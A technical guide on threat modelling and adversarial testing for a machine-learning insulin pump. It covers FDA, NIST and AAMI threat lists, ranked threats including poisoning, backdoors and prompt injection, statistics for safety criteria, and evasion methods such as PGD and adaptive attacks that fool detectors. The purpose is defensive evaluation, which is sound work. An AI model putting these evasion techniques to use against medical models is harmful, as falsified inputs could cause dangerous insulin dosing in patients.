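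CR515, a 26-page report that AAMI sells for $189, sets out fifteen types of threat. A free summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, names some of them in five groups: poisoning, evasion, attacks that extract training data, attacks on the integrity of outputs, and attacks through the supply chain. CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's general document on managing security risk, as ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025* explains.

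*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, known as AI 100-2. The OECD, which keeps a catalogue of AI policies, says the taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The goals are to damage availability, integrity or privacy. For predictive models like the pump's, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, it also covers supply chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of AI agents.

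All three documents include evasion, poisoning and the extraction of private information. CR515 also includes tampering with a model's output, which for the pump would mean changing the probability after the model has calculated it. The FDA's seven risks do not include output tampering, tampered libraries or hijacked updates, though the agency's general cybersecurity guidance covers the last two. NIST lists supply chain attacks under generative AI, which could mislead a pump manufacturer into overlooking them, even though the pump's small predictive model may depend on the same public libraries.

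The FDA includes overfitting, bias and drift in its list of attacks because an attacker could cause or exploit them, for example by shifting the input data slightly over time. All three can also occur without an attacker. A model is overfitted when it has learned quirks of its training data that do not hold for other patients. Drift can happen because the patients change, or because records arrive with missing or duplicated values.

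An evaluator should describe each threat as an attacker's action rather than a symptom. For example, a team can test "someone gradually alters the recordings that patients upload." "The model drifts" is less useful because an attack, a worn sensor or a change in patients' diets could each cause drift.

FDA reviewers seem to be taking these lists seriously. Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about the security of AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of the questions surprised companies whose products have only a USB port. This evidence comes from one law firm and its clients, but it suggests that a threat model would draw questions if it listed no threats to the machine-learning model.

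### Attacks through connected equipment

The 2025 study by Mitra and colleagues provides the most useful evidence on how an attacker might reach a medical model. They focused on attacks that feed false data to a finished model, which they consider the easiest to carry out on these devices and the hardest to detect.

Their method begins with a diagram of the system, adapted from a template. The device's designers then fill in two questionnaires about what outside equipment the device accepts and what technology each piece uses, such as its operating system and wireless protocol. Software searches public databases for known flaws in that technology, and for recalls and injuries involving similar devices. A language model then drafts the steps someone could take to exploit a flaw and mislead the medical model, and security analysts decide which scenarios still need a defence.

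In earlier work, the researchers had analysed 15 ML-enabled devices by hand and judged 11 susceptible to false data, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. The weaknesses an attacker could exploit often had little to do with machine learning. One product that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease used a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer, and Windows 7 has known vulnerabilities. A breast cancer detector received its images from a type of hospital archive server that also had a security flaw.

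These results describe plausible routes of attack rather than successful break-ins, because the researchers matched published flaws to equipment. In several cases they had to guess what kind of model a device used because the manufacturer had not disclosed it. Fifteen devices are also too few to give a reliable rate for the whole market.

Their most relevant example for the pump is d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. They chose low glucose as the hazard and excess insulin as its cause. The language model then produced a nine-step scenario in which an attacker gets in through a flaw in the patient's home router, alters glucose readings on their way to the app's model, and causes an overdose. Nobody carried out this attack, but the scenario shows why the diagram has to include more than the product, since the app's manufacturer neither made nor chose the router.

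Hallajiyan and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, automated more of the process in 2026 and applied it to five devices cleared by the FDA. For each technology in a device, their tool fetched up to ten of the most recent known flaws, 165 in all. A language model selected 57 as usable for feeding false data to the device, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those by hand. All but one of the confirmed flaws dated from 2025, and 14 had no patch.

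A threat model finished in 2024 would therefore have missed nearly all of these flaws, although the researchers looked only at recent flaws, which exaggerates the effect. They also told the language model to reject flaws that could only stop a device from working, so the count leaves out denial of service.

### Incidents, recalls and demonstrations

A known flaw has not necessarily been exploited. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse event reports for ML-enabled devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common specific problems were poor image quality (421 reports), false negatives (103) and high readings (73). The researchers caution that finding the root cause of such events takes deeper investigation. A failing sensor and a forged measurement could both be recorded as "high readings".

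Security flaws have led to recalls of insulin pumps. One recall of a remote control accessory, in the FDA's most serious class, affected over 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because a stranger nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery. These recalls are evidence of weaknesses in real products, but not of attacks on patients. The flaws were in wireless connections rather than in machine learning models.

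Chase and colleagues cite a ransomware attack that disrupted care. Ransomware locks up data until the victim pays, and this attack hit the cloud services of Elekta, a company that makes radiotherapy equipment. It affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities, and the attackers did not need to mislead a model.

Evaluators get much of their knowledge of attacks on models from research papers. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats to all kinds of machine-learning systems. They took 26 from ATLAS, MITRE's public database of attacks on AI, 12 from the AI Incident Database, which records harms from AI in use, and the other 55 from the research literature. The school bus and stop sign examples are laboratory demonstrations from such research, which show that an attack can work under the researchers' conditions.

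None of the incidents described here is a confirmed attack on the model inside a marketed medical device, but such an attack might go unrecognised. If false readings made an insulin pump miss low blood sugar, the patient's doctor could reasonably blame the sensor. An evaluator therefore shouldn't drop a threat just because there is no recorded case.

### What makes a threat emerging

An emerging threat is one that is becoming practical faster than manufacturers can redesign their products. The attack itself may be old.

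AI is making one tedious part of an attacker's work much faster. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that a person needs about two minutes to judge whether a known flaw is relevant to a device, and another ten to outline an attack that uses it. Their tool took 5 seconds for the first task and 12 seconds for the second. For the retinal screening system, they estimate that the work would take 5.5 hours by hand and about three minutes with the tool, though their own averages imply closer to nine minutes.

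More than a third of the flaws the tool selected were irrelevant. The researchers report 95.3% accuracy for the attack scenarios, but this is an average across the five devices, and two other language models did the judging. Of the 36 scenarios, 32 passed, or 89%. Current models could probably do better, because the study used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built the tool for defenders and instructed it not to write attack code, but attackers face the same search and could use similar help. The tool also works only with published flaws. AI that finds new flaws is a greater worry for manufacturers, since unreported flaws have no patch. AI may also introduce flaws. Chase and colleagues warn that AI-generated code could contain unusual bugs that existing analysis tools miss because they look for familiar patterns.

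Weak update keys show how an old threat can become urgent while the device stays the same. Some devices check updates with RSA, a widely used method of digital signature. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a public key. The public key contains a very large number *N*, where

*N* = *p* × *q*

and *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *N* can work out the private key and sign a malicious update that the device will accept as genuine. The more bits *N* has, the harder this is.

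By 2020, researchers had factored an 829-bit number from a public RSA challenge. Better hardware and software make it possible to factor longer numbers, and AI coding agents could speed up the development of that software. NIST's SP 800-131A, which sets acceptable key lengths for US federal agencies, disallowed 1024-bit RSA for generating signatures after 2013.

A 1024-bit number is considerably harder to factor than an 829-bit one, but a pump sold in 2026 may still be in use five years later. If its public key is stored in read-only memory, the manufacturer cannot replace the key with a longer one. The evaluator can test for this weakness without factoring anything, by looking up the key length in the design documents and treating 1024 bits as a failure.

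### Ranking the pump's threats

The threats below are ranked by how badly an attack could hurt a patient, how easily someone could carry it out, and how many patients it could reach. The ranking assumes that the pump accepts only signed updates, checks them with a key much longer than 1024 bits, and has no language model in its app.

False readings come first because they can cause a severe low without a break-in at the manufacturer. A tampered update could harm far more people, and another team might reasonably rank it first, but it comes second here because the attacker would need the signing key or control of the manufacturer's release system. It could move to first if that key were only 1024 bits long. Jamming ranks above the supply chain attacks because it takes much less skill, although the patient has a better chance of noticing it.

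| Rank | Threat | What the attacker needs | Physical harm | Patients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False readings that hide a coming low (spoofing or evasion) | Access to the sensor, or radio range and a way past the pump's message checks | Insulin continues into a severe low | Usually one at a time |
| 2 | Tampered update, model file or threshold | The signing key, or control of the release system | Missed lows | Everyone who installs the update |
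| 3 | Blocked readings (denial of service) | A radio jammer nearby | No warning of a low, or high glucose if the pump stops | Anyone within range |
| 4 | Malicious software library or shared model | A way into a supplier or public repository | Up to and including missed lows | Everyone whose pump contains it |
| 5 | Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Unnoticed influence over the recordings or the training process | Missed lows, possibly only when a trigger appears | Everyone with that version of the model |
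| 6 | False readings that stop insulin unnecessarily | The same access as for rank 1 | High glucose, developing more slowly | Usually one at a time |
| 7 | Model theft | One pump and the skill to extract its model | None directly, but it makes rank 1 easier | Everyone, indirectly |
| 8 | Data leakage | Access to the app, server or training data | None directly; loss of privacy | Everyone with stored records |
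| 9 | Prompt injection | A language model that can affect the pump | None unless the manufacturer adds one | None at present |

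## Writing the safety criterion

The pump's top-ranked threat is false readings that hide a coming low. Before testing the pump, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass. Suppose a team attacks the pump on 3,000 simulated nights, and on four of them it keeps delivering insulin during a low. If nobody has set a limit, the manufacturer can argue that four failures are acceptable, and a sceptical reviewer can argue that even one is too many. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a final draft of international guidance on machine learning, therefore advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development.

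### From a harm to a pass condition

The evaluator starts by identifying the harm. Here, the patient's glucose falls dangerously low because the pump keeps delivering insulin. This harm is of the highest severity because a severe low can kill a sleeping patient. Severity determines how strict the limit on the failure rate should be. An attack that stops insulin unnecessarily does harm more slowly, so the evaluator could accept a higher failure rate for it.

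The next part of the criterion is the attack budget, meaning the limits that the test places on the attacker. In this example, the attacker knows the model fully and can interfere with the sensor under the skin, shifting each reading by up to 10 mg/dL. The manufacturer has to justify that limit, perhaps with laboratory measurements of how far such interference can shift a reading. The pump's rejection of sudden jumps would not justify it, because an attacker could shift the readings away from the true values gradually.

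The test should measure a failure as close to the harm as possible. The example therefore counts a failure when insulin is still flowing as the patient's true glucose drops below 70 mg/dL, and doesn't count isolated wrong predictions. This criterion is still rather lenient, because a pump passes if it suspends insulin just five minutes before the low, even though the insulin already delivered will keep lowering glucose. A stricter team could require the pump to act earlier.

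The team also needs a rule for lows that the pump misses without an attack. In this example, the test uses only lows that the pump catches when it is not under attack, so the result measures the effect of the attack. Ordinary misses then need a separate limit, because otherwise a pump that missed half of all lows could pass.

The last two parts are the threshold and the confidence required. With those added, the criterion reads:

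*When an attacker who knows the model shifts sensor readings by up to 10 mg/dL, insulin is still flowing as true glucose drops below 70 mg/dL in less than 0.1% of the lows that the pump would otherwise have caught. The test must show this with 95% confidence.*

The 10 mg/dL and the 0.1% are choices made for the example.

### Three forms of criterion

A failure rate makes little sense for some threats. If someone discovers how to forge messages from the patient's sensor, the forgery will probably work every time. For such threats, evaluators usually require that skilled testers find no way to exploit the device after a defined effort. The pump's criterion might be that two experienced testers, given the design documents and ten pumps, fail to make a pump accept a forged reading in four weeks.

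The idea of measuring security by effort goes back at least to Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Engineers often measure reliability against running time, but a system can run for years without a security breach simply because nobody attacks it. The researchers proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, skill and hours spent practising on another copy. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, then

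*R*(*e*) = *P*(*E* > *e*)

is the chance that the system withstands an effort of *e*.

One team's failure to compromise the pump is weak evidence about this curve, because the testers might have succeeded in the fifth week. Attacks also take less effort as attackers gain automated tools like the one built by Hallajiyan and colleagues. Before the pump wears out, an attacker could do in a few days what takes testers four weeks today.

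The second form requires the failure rate to be below a limit, with stated confidence, as in the criterion above. It suits attacks whose success depends on circumstances, such as how fast the patient's glucose is falling. However, the rate describes only the attack the testers used, and a better-designed attack within the same budget might succeed more often.

A proof avoids that problem. For a recorded window of readings *x* that should trigger a suspension, the manufacturer would prove that

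*f*(*x*′) ≥ τ for every *x*′ in which each reading is within 10 mg/dL of the original.

No attacker who stayed within the bound could then hide that low. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. A proof about the pump's model would not cover a mistake in the preprocessing code. A proof about one window would also not cover the next patient's readings, unless the manufacturer could extend it to every window the pump might receive.

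The pump needs more than one form of safety criterion. A criterion based on a defined effort suits forged messages, while one based on a rate or a proof suits small shifts at the sensor.

### The dispute over probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This works well for a part such as a battery, because engineers can estimate its failure rate from records of similar batteries, and it is reasonable to tolerate a rare failure more than a common one with the same consequences.

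The FDA rejects this approach for cyberattacks. Its 2026 guidance says that the likelihood of an incident cannot be quantified from historical data or modelling, and instead uses exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume worst-case exploitability and add protections to match, or justify a milder assessment that will hold for the device's whole life. The FDA also asks for the scoring method, the acceptance criteria, and an explanation of how security risks feed into the separate safety assessment.

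Gregory Wyss, a risk analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, gives a good explanation of why attacks differ from battery failures. Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, compares two equations:

safety risk = frequency of the initiating event × *P*(harm | event) × severity

security risk = *P*(attack) × *P*(harm | attack) × severity

The vertical bar means "given". An attacker chooses a target partly by how likely the attack is to work and how much damage it would do, so the first term in the second equation depends on the other two. A battery, by contrast, is no more likely to fail when the consequences would be worse. If the manufacturer secures the pump's radio link, attackers may turn to the update server, making an attack on updates more likely even though nothing about the updates has changed.

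Wyss accepts that analysts can always put a number on their beliefs about an attack, but he considers that number a poor basis for long-term decisions because the uncertainty is enormous and the number can change overnight. He would use the difficulty of the attack instead, since it changes more slowly and defenders can influence it.

There is also a good case for numerical probabilities. Without them, an evaluator cannot easily compare the risk of an attack with the benefit of the pump, or decide whether another month of testing is worth the delay. Exploitability is already a rough judgement of likelihood, and an earlier FDA draft on devices already in use referred to the "likelihood of exploit". Scores that avoid probability have problems too. The trade magazine MPO lists more than a dozen scoring schemes and notes that people have valid complaints about all of them. CVSS, a widely used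 scheme, dropped physical damage from its third version and restored it under another name in the fourth.

Security researchers produce some probabilities from data. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely it is that attackers will exploit a published flaw, typically within 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw, partly because the existing scores include values known to be inaccurate. These estimates can help a manufacturer decide which software library to patch first. They don't help with a new way of misleading the pump's own model, because a new method has no history and no entry in a public database.

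A conditional rate could resolve the dispute. It is how often harm follows a given attack, which is the middle term of Wyss's security equation. A team can measure it on a test bench without guessing whether anyone will attack. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* similarly argues for measuring an attack's chance of success, because data on the threat itself is poor or arrives too late.

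The conditional rate is compatible with the FDA's position because it does not predict how often incidents will occur. A manufacturer can also use it in a safety assessment under ISO 14971 by assuming that the attack happens. For the pump, the entry would be "given interference at the sensor, insulin continues into a low less than 0.1% of the time". This rate is per attack, so the chance of harm grows if someone tries every night. It also applies to only one kind of attacker, since a more capable one might succeed more often.

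### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that the pump fails in a proportion *p* of scenarios. It passes any one scenario with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent scenarios in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The team wants a pump that is only just bad enough to reject to have at most a small chance, α, of getting through by luck. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The condition is therefore

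(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(α). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient sample is

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number. For a limit of 0.1%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2. The team needs 2,995 scenarios without a failure. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p* at 95% confidence, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests.

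| Limit on the failure rate | Clean scenarios needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The 95% means that a pump with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the pump has a 95% chance of being safe, or even that its failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

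Pumps that meet the limit can also often fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the pump will fail at least one of the 2,995 scenarios about 78% of the time. At 0.01%, it will do so 26% of the time. A manufacturer therefore needs a pump that is much better than the limit, or a larger test that allows some failures. Allowing one failure raises the sample to about 4,740 scenarios. The team has to choose between these options before testing starts, because adding scenarios after seeing a failure would reduce the confidence level the test was designed to provide.

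If the pump fails and engineers change the model, the team restarts the count from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so earlier clean results no longer describe the product. The team should use new scenarios, since engineers may have tuned the repair to the old ones. It should also report every attempt, because a pump exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five separate tests.

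### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion

A limit of 0.1% may seem lax for a device that can kill. Civil aviation has a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even meeting this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Similarly, 100,000 pumps make about 10.5 billion predictions a year, so one dangerous error per billion predictions would still mean about ten a year.

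Showing that a product meets such a target is difficult. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

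Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a run without failures. If the tester starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours of perfect operation, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a device runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. A tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion. Anyone who tests for much less and still expects a billion failure-free hours must have held most of that confidence before the test.

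Both papers examined possible shortcuts. Removing faults as they appear helps less over time, because the faults that cause errors most often appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A developer's good record also adds little. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer that has succeeded in all ten of its past projects has an expected chance of 11/12, or 92%, of succeeding in the next one.

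Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority result. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each failed independently once in a million inputs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The pump's manufacturer would face an extreme form of this problem if it added a second model. It could not multiply the two failure rates together because, as with GlucOS, both models would receive the same false readings.

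Later writers mostly accept the arithmetic but disagree about what to do. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot establish limits low enough for systems such as avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more favourable to quantification. He argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

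*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini, two of the original critics, give the most useful reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. With these tests, doubt shifts to the test equipment, including the part that decides whether each answer was correct.

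For example, if the pump's small model takes a thousandth of a second to run, one processor could make three billion predictions in about 35 days. It would be harder to find three billion different, realistic lows. The *PMB-NN* recordings contain about 320,000 readings from only 25 people. A simulator could generate more, but the result would then depend on how closely its simulated patients resemble real ones.

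It is often better to design the product so that its software does not need such extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more protection must get it from something else. In the pump, a separate circuit that does not use the glucose readings could enforce a fixed cap on the insulin delivered over a few hours. Even an attack that made the model err every time would then do less harm.

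### When the attacker chooses the case

The sample-size formula depends on assumptions that are reasonable for random failures but often false for attacks. It assumes that the testers apply the same attack in the same way throughout, because *p* is the failure rate under that attack. If they add random noise to the readings and see no failures in 2,995 scenarios, the result applies only to random noise. An attacker who calculates the most damaging change could succeed far more often within the same 10 mg/dL limit.

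The scenarios must also be independent. Consecutive windows overlap heavily, and 2,995 of them cover little more than ten days of data from one person, which might include only a handful of separate lows. Using more people helps, but if susceptibility to the attack depends mainly on the patient's metabolism, thousands of clean scenarios from 25 people amount to only 25 observations. By the same formula, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of patients are susceptible.

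The scenarios must represent the situations in which attacks will happen, which the attacker can partly choose. Suppose the pump has a weakness that appears only when glucose falls very slowly after evening exercise, as it does in one low in 2,000. A random sample of 2,995 lows has a 22% chance of including no such case, in which case the pump would pass. But an attacker who has studied the model on another pump can wait for an evening when the patient goes running, and their success rate could then be close to 100%.

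Attackers also change their methods. Littlewood and colleagues expected them to begin with the attacks they thought most promising, abandon those that failed, and invent new ones as they learned about the system. Security therefore never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability engineers rely on. The researchers thought some of these effects might cancel out when many attackers target one system, but left this to be tested by experiment.

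The 2,995 scenarios can still reveal a pump that fails often under a known attack, and they allow a fair comparison between two versions of the model. The criterion should name the attack, describe how the team will select patients and lows, and count separate lows rather than overlapping windows.

The criterion also needs a second condition, because an attacker can choose the circumstances of an attack. Testers who know the model and its defences should spend a defined amount of effort looking for the circumstances in which the pump does worst. If they find a kind of low that they can hide reliably, and that an attacker could recognise or bring about in advance, the pump fails the criterion, however rare such lows are in the random sample.

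## Testing with manipulated inputs

The pump's safety criterion assumes an attacker who knows the model and can shift each glucose reading by up to 10 mg/dL. Testers check whether the pump meets this criterion with an evasion test. They act as the attacker, altering the readings in recordings of real lows to see whether the pump still suspends insulin in time. The most damaging alterations are hard to find, and if testers search poorly, an unsafe pump can pass.

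### Searching for the worst change

Testers begin with cases that the model handles correctly, since an attack can't break a prediction that was already wrong. For the pump, these are recorded lows that it catches in time. They fix the attack budget, search for the most damaging change to each recording within that budget, and replay the altered recording through the pump's software. They then count the lows at which insulin is still flowing.

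The search is like training in reverse. Training changes the model's parameters to make the error *L* small. The tester leaves the parameters alone and changes the readings to make the error large. For a window of true readings *x* with the correct answer *y* (here, "a low is coming"), the problem is to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) subject to |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading *i*

where ε is the limit on each shift, 10 mg/dL in this case. Nobody can try every possibility. With whole-number shifts, each of the 12 readings can take 21 values, which makes about 7 quadrillion combinations for a single window.

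The usual shortcut is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes as the most common method for attacks with this kind of limit. The tester first calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each reading. The tester then moves every reading a small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any reading that has gone past the limit, and repeats. Each round, in the notation of Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, simplified slightly, is

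new *x*′ = Clip(*x*′ + α · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)))

Here ∇*L* is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each reading, α is the step size, and "Clip" pulls the result back within the limit. In *ROAST*, for example, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) attacked a glucose forecasting model using ten steps of 4 mg/dL within a limit of 20 mg/dL. Testers usually repeat the search from several random starting points, because it can settle on a change that is more harmful than similar changes but not the most harmful overall. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes only one large step.

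Random noise is a poor substitute for this search. Suppose a model's output depends equally on all *n* of its inputs. If every input is shifted so that it pushes the output the same way, the total effect grows in proportion to *n*. Random shifts partly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with √*n*. With the pump's 12 readings, an attack found by the search is about 3.5 times as strong as noise of the same size. With an image of 256 by 256 pixels, it is 256 times as strong. This helps explain why invisible changes can fool an image model, and it is a reason not to assume that results from images apply to the pump.

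Testing the pump also requires a more careful search than testing an image classifier. The pump's windows overlap, so the testers have to find one altered series that misleads it at every prediction until the low begins. The budget limits how large a fall the series can hide. If the shifts drift from −10 to +10 mg/dL over an hour, a true fall of 20 mg/dL looks flat, but any further fall will show. Searching a finished recording also lets the attacker use readings that wouldn't yet exist during a real attack. This makes the test harsher than a real attack, which is acceptable for a safety test if the testers say so.

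### Heart recordings and believable changes

Han and colleagues ran the best-known medical experiment of this kind, published as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). They attacked a model that sorted electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. They used 8,528 recordings and kept a tenth for testing. The model was right about 88% of the time before the attack.

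Ordinary PGD added square-edged jumps that no heart produces. When two clinicians compared the altered recordings with the originals, they identified the altered ones 95% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore searched only for smooth changes, and the clinicians then identified the altered recordings 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The smooth changes still altered the model's diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly.

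The clinicians also looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they judged that both recordings showed the same class of rhythm in 246.5 pairs. Without this check, the 74% would not show that the model was making mistakes, because the model would be right to change its answer if an alteration really did make a normal heartbeat look like atrial fibrillation.

The attack required full knowledge of the model and the ability to change the data directly. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers thought this unlikely to be possible in the real world, though they still wanted such devices tested before approval. The experiment shows a model's weaknesses but not how an attacker would get the access needed to exploit them.

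### Tests with queries only

A tester with no access to the model's parameters can't calculate the gradient directly, so the tester submits an altered input, checks the output, keeps the change if it made the output worse, and tries again. The number of tries counts toward the attack budget.

*Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tests attacks on a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland, allowing 500 queries to the model per image. The overlap between the model's outline and a radiologist's was scored from 0 to 1. Across 31 test images, the average score was 0.76 without an attack. A generic attack, which changed one pixel at a time, lowered the average by 0.01. An attack designed for ultrasound, which strengthened the image's natural graininess near the edge of the lump, lowered it by 0.29.

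A manufacturer who had run only the generic attack might have declared the model robust, even though 500 queries could change fewer than 1% of each image's 65,536 pixels. The comparison between the two attacks isn't entirely fair, because the tailored attack changed some pixels more than five times as much as the generic one. It also guided its search with the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would probably not have. Dietrich and McShannon therefore describe their experiment as a stress test.

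The glucose results are less alarming than they look. In a 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a public forecasting model using recordings from six people with type 1 diabetes. The attacker could change only the sensor readings and did not know the model's structure. The model misread 28% to 100% of low-glucose cases as high after meals, depending on the patient, and 72.4% to 100% in the fasting scenario.

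These attacks were allowed to make very large changes to the readings. The altered readings had to be at least 125 mg/dL in the fasting scenario and 180 mg/dL after meals. Disguising a true reading of 65 would therefore mean adding at least 60 mg/dL, six times the limit in the pump's criterion. A model that receives a run of readings near 180 and predicts high glucose is arguably working correctly. The experiment is good evidence that spoofed readings are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about small shifts. The difference between patients is a more useful result for the pump, because an average over all six would hide the person for whom every attack worked.

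Some failures also matter more than others. *Learning from the Good Ones* gives a weight of 64 to a low that the model mistakes for a high, and 16 to a low that it mistakes for normal glucose. The researchers chose these weights without specialist advice. The weights suit a system that recommends a dose, because a false high may lead to extra insulin. The fictional pump can only continue or suspend delivery, so either mistake has the same result and its testers should weight them equally.

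An attacker who can't query the target may still develop changes to inputs on a similar model and hope that they work on the real one. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues studied this kind of transfer on four sets of medical images in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026). They concluded that attack success rate alone is an inadequate measure of robustness, because it leaves out the size of the change, the quality of the altered image, and whether the attack works on other models. The pump's testers should therefore also try changes developed on a substitute model.

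### How a weak test makes a device look robust

Suppose the pump's software rounds each reading to the nearest 10 mg/dL before passing it to the model. A tiny change in a reading usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The testers record no failures, but an attacker can still mislead the model by pushing a reading from one rounded value to the next. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the standard warning about defences that merely hide the gradient in this way. Testers can avoid this problem by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when they calculate the gradient, or by querying the model repeatedly to search for inputs that mislead it.

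A search can also stop too early. Five steps of 1 mg/dL cannot reach a limit of 10 mg/dL. Even a search with plenty of steps may be badly tuned, and a chest X-ray study shows signs of this. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (August 2026), Pal, Narayanan and colleagues had full access to three types of classifier. They measured performance as the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one task, PGD lowered a classifier's performance only from 0.756 to 0.745, while an attack that used an image generator to redraw the X-ray lowered it to 0.565.

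PGD also did less damage than the single-step method in three of the study's six comparisons. PGD essentially repeats the same step with corrections, so it should rarely do worse under the same limit. Either PGD was poorly tuned or the limits differed, so the classifier's apparent resistance to it is weak evidence of robustness.

The redrawn images should also be treated with some caution. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of them when the task involved one disease, but for only 73.8% when it involved several. In about a quarter of the images for the multi-disease task, the attack may have changed what the image showed.

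Simple comparisons can expose many weak tests:

| What the testers compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| One large step with many small ones | The single step breaks more cases |
| The planned search with a longer one | The success rate is still rising when the search ends |
| Full knowledge with queries only | The queries break more cases |
| The planned limit with a huge one, such as 200 mg/dL | Many cases still survive |
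| Searched changes with random noise | The noise does about as well |
| An attack designed for the defence with one that ignores it | The designed attack does no better |

The last check, from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), is to treat similar results for the two attacks as a warning sign. For one defence that the paper examined, the supposedly stronger attack had only averaged the results of several ineffective ones.

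### Attacking the defence on its own terms

An adaptive attack is one that testers design with full knowledge of the defence. Say the manufacturer adds a detector that rejects suspicious glucose readings. Testers who ignore it will search for readings that mislead the model, and the detector may catch most of them. Adaptive testers search for readings that mislead the model and also look normal to the detector. If *D*(*x*′) is the detector's suspicion score, they can maximise

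*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) − λ*D*(*x*′)

where λ sets how much weight they give to avoiding detection. They try several values, because too small a λ gets the attack caught and too large a λ makes it harmless.

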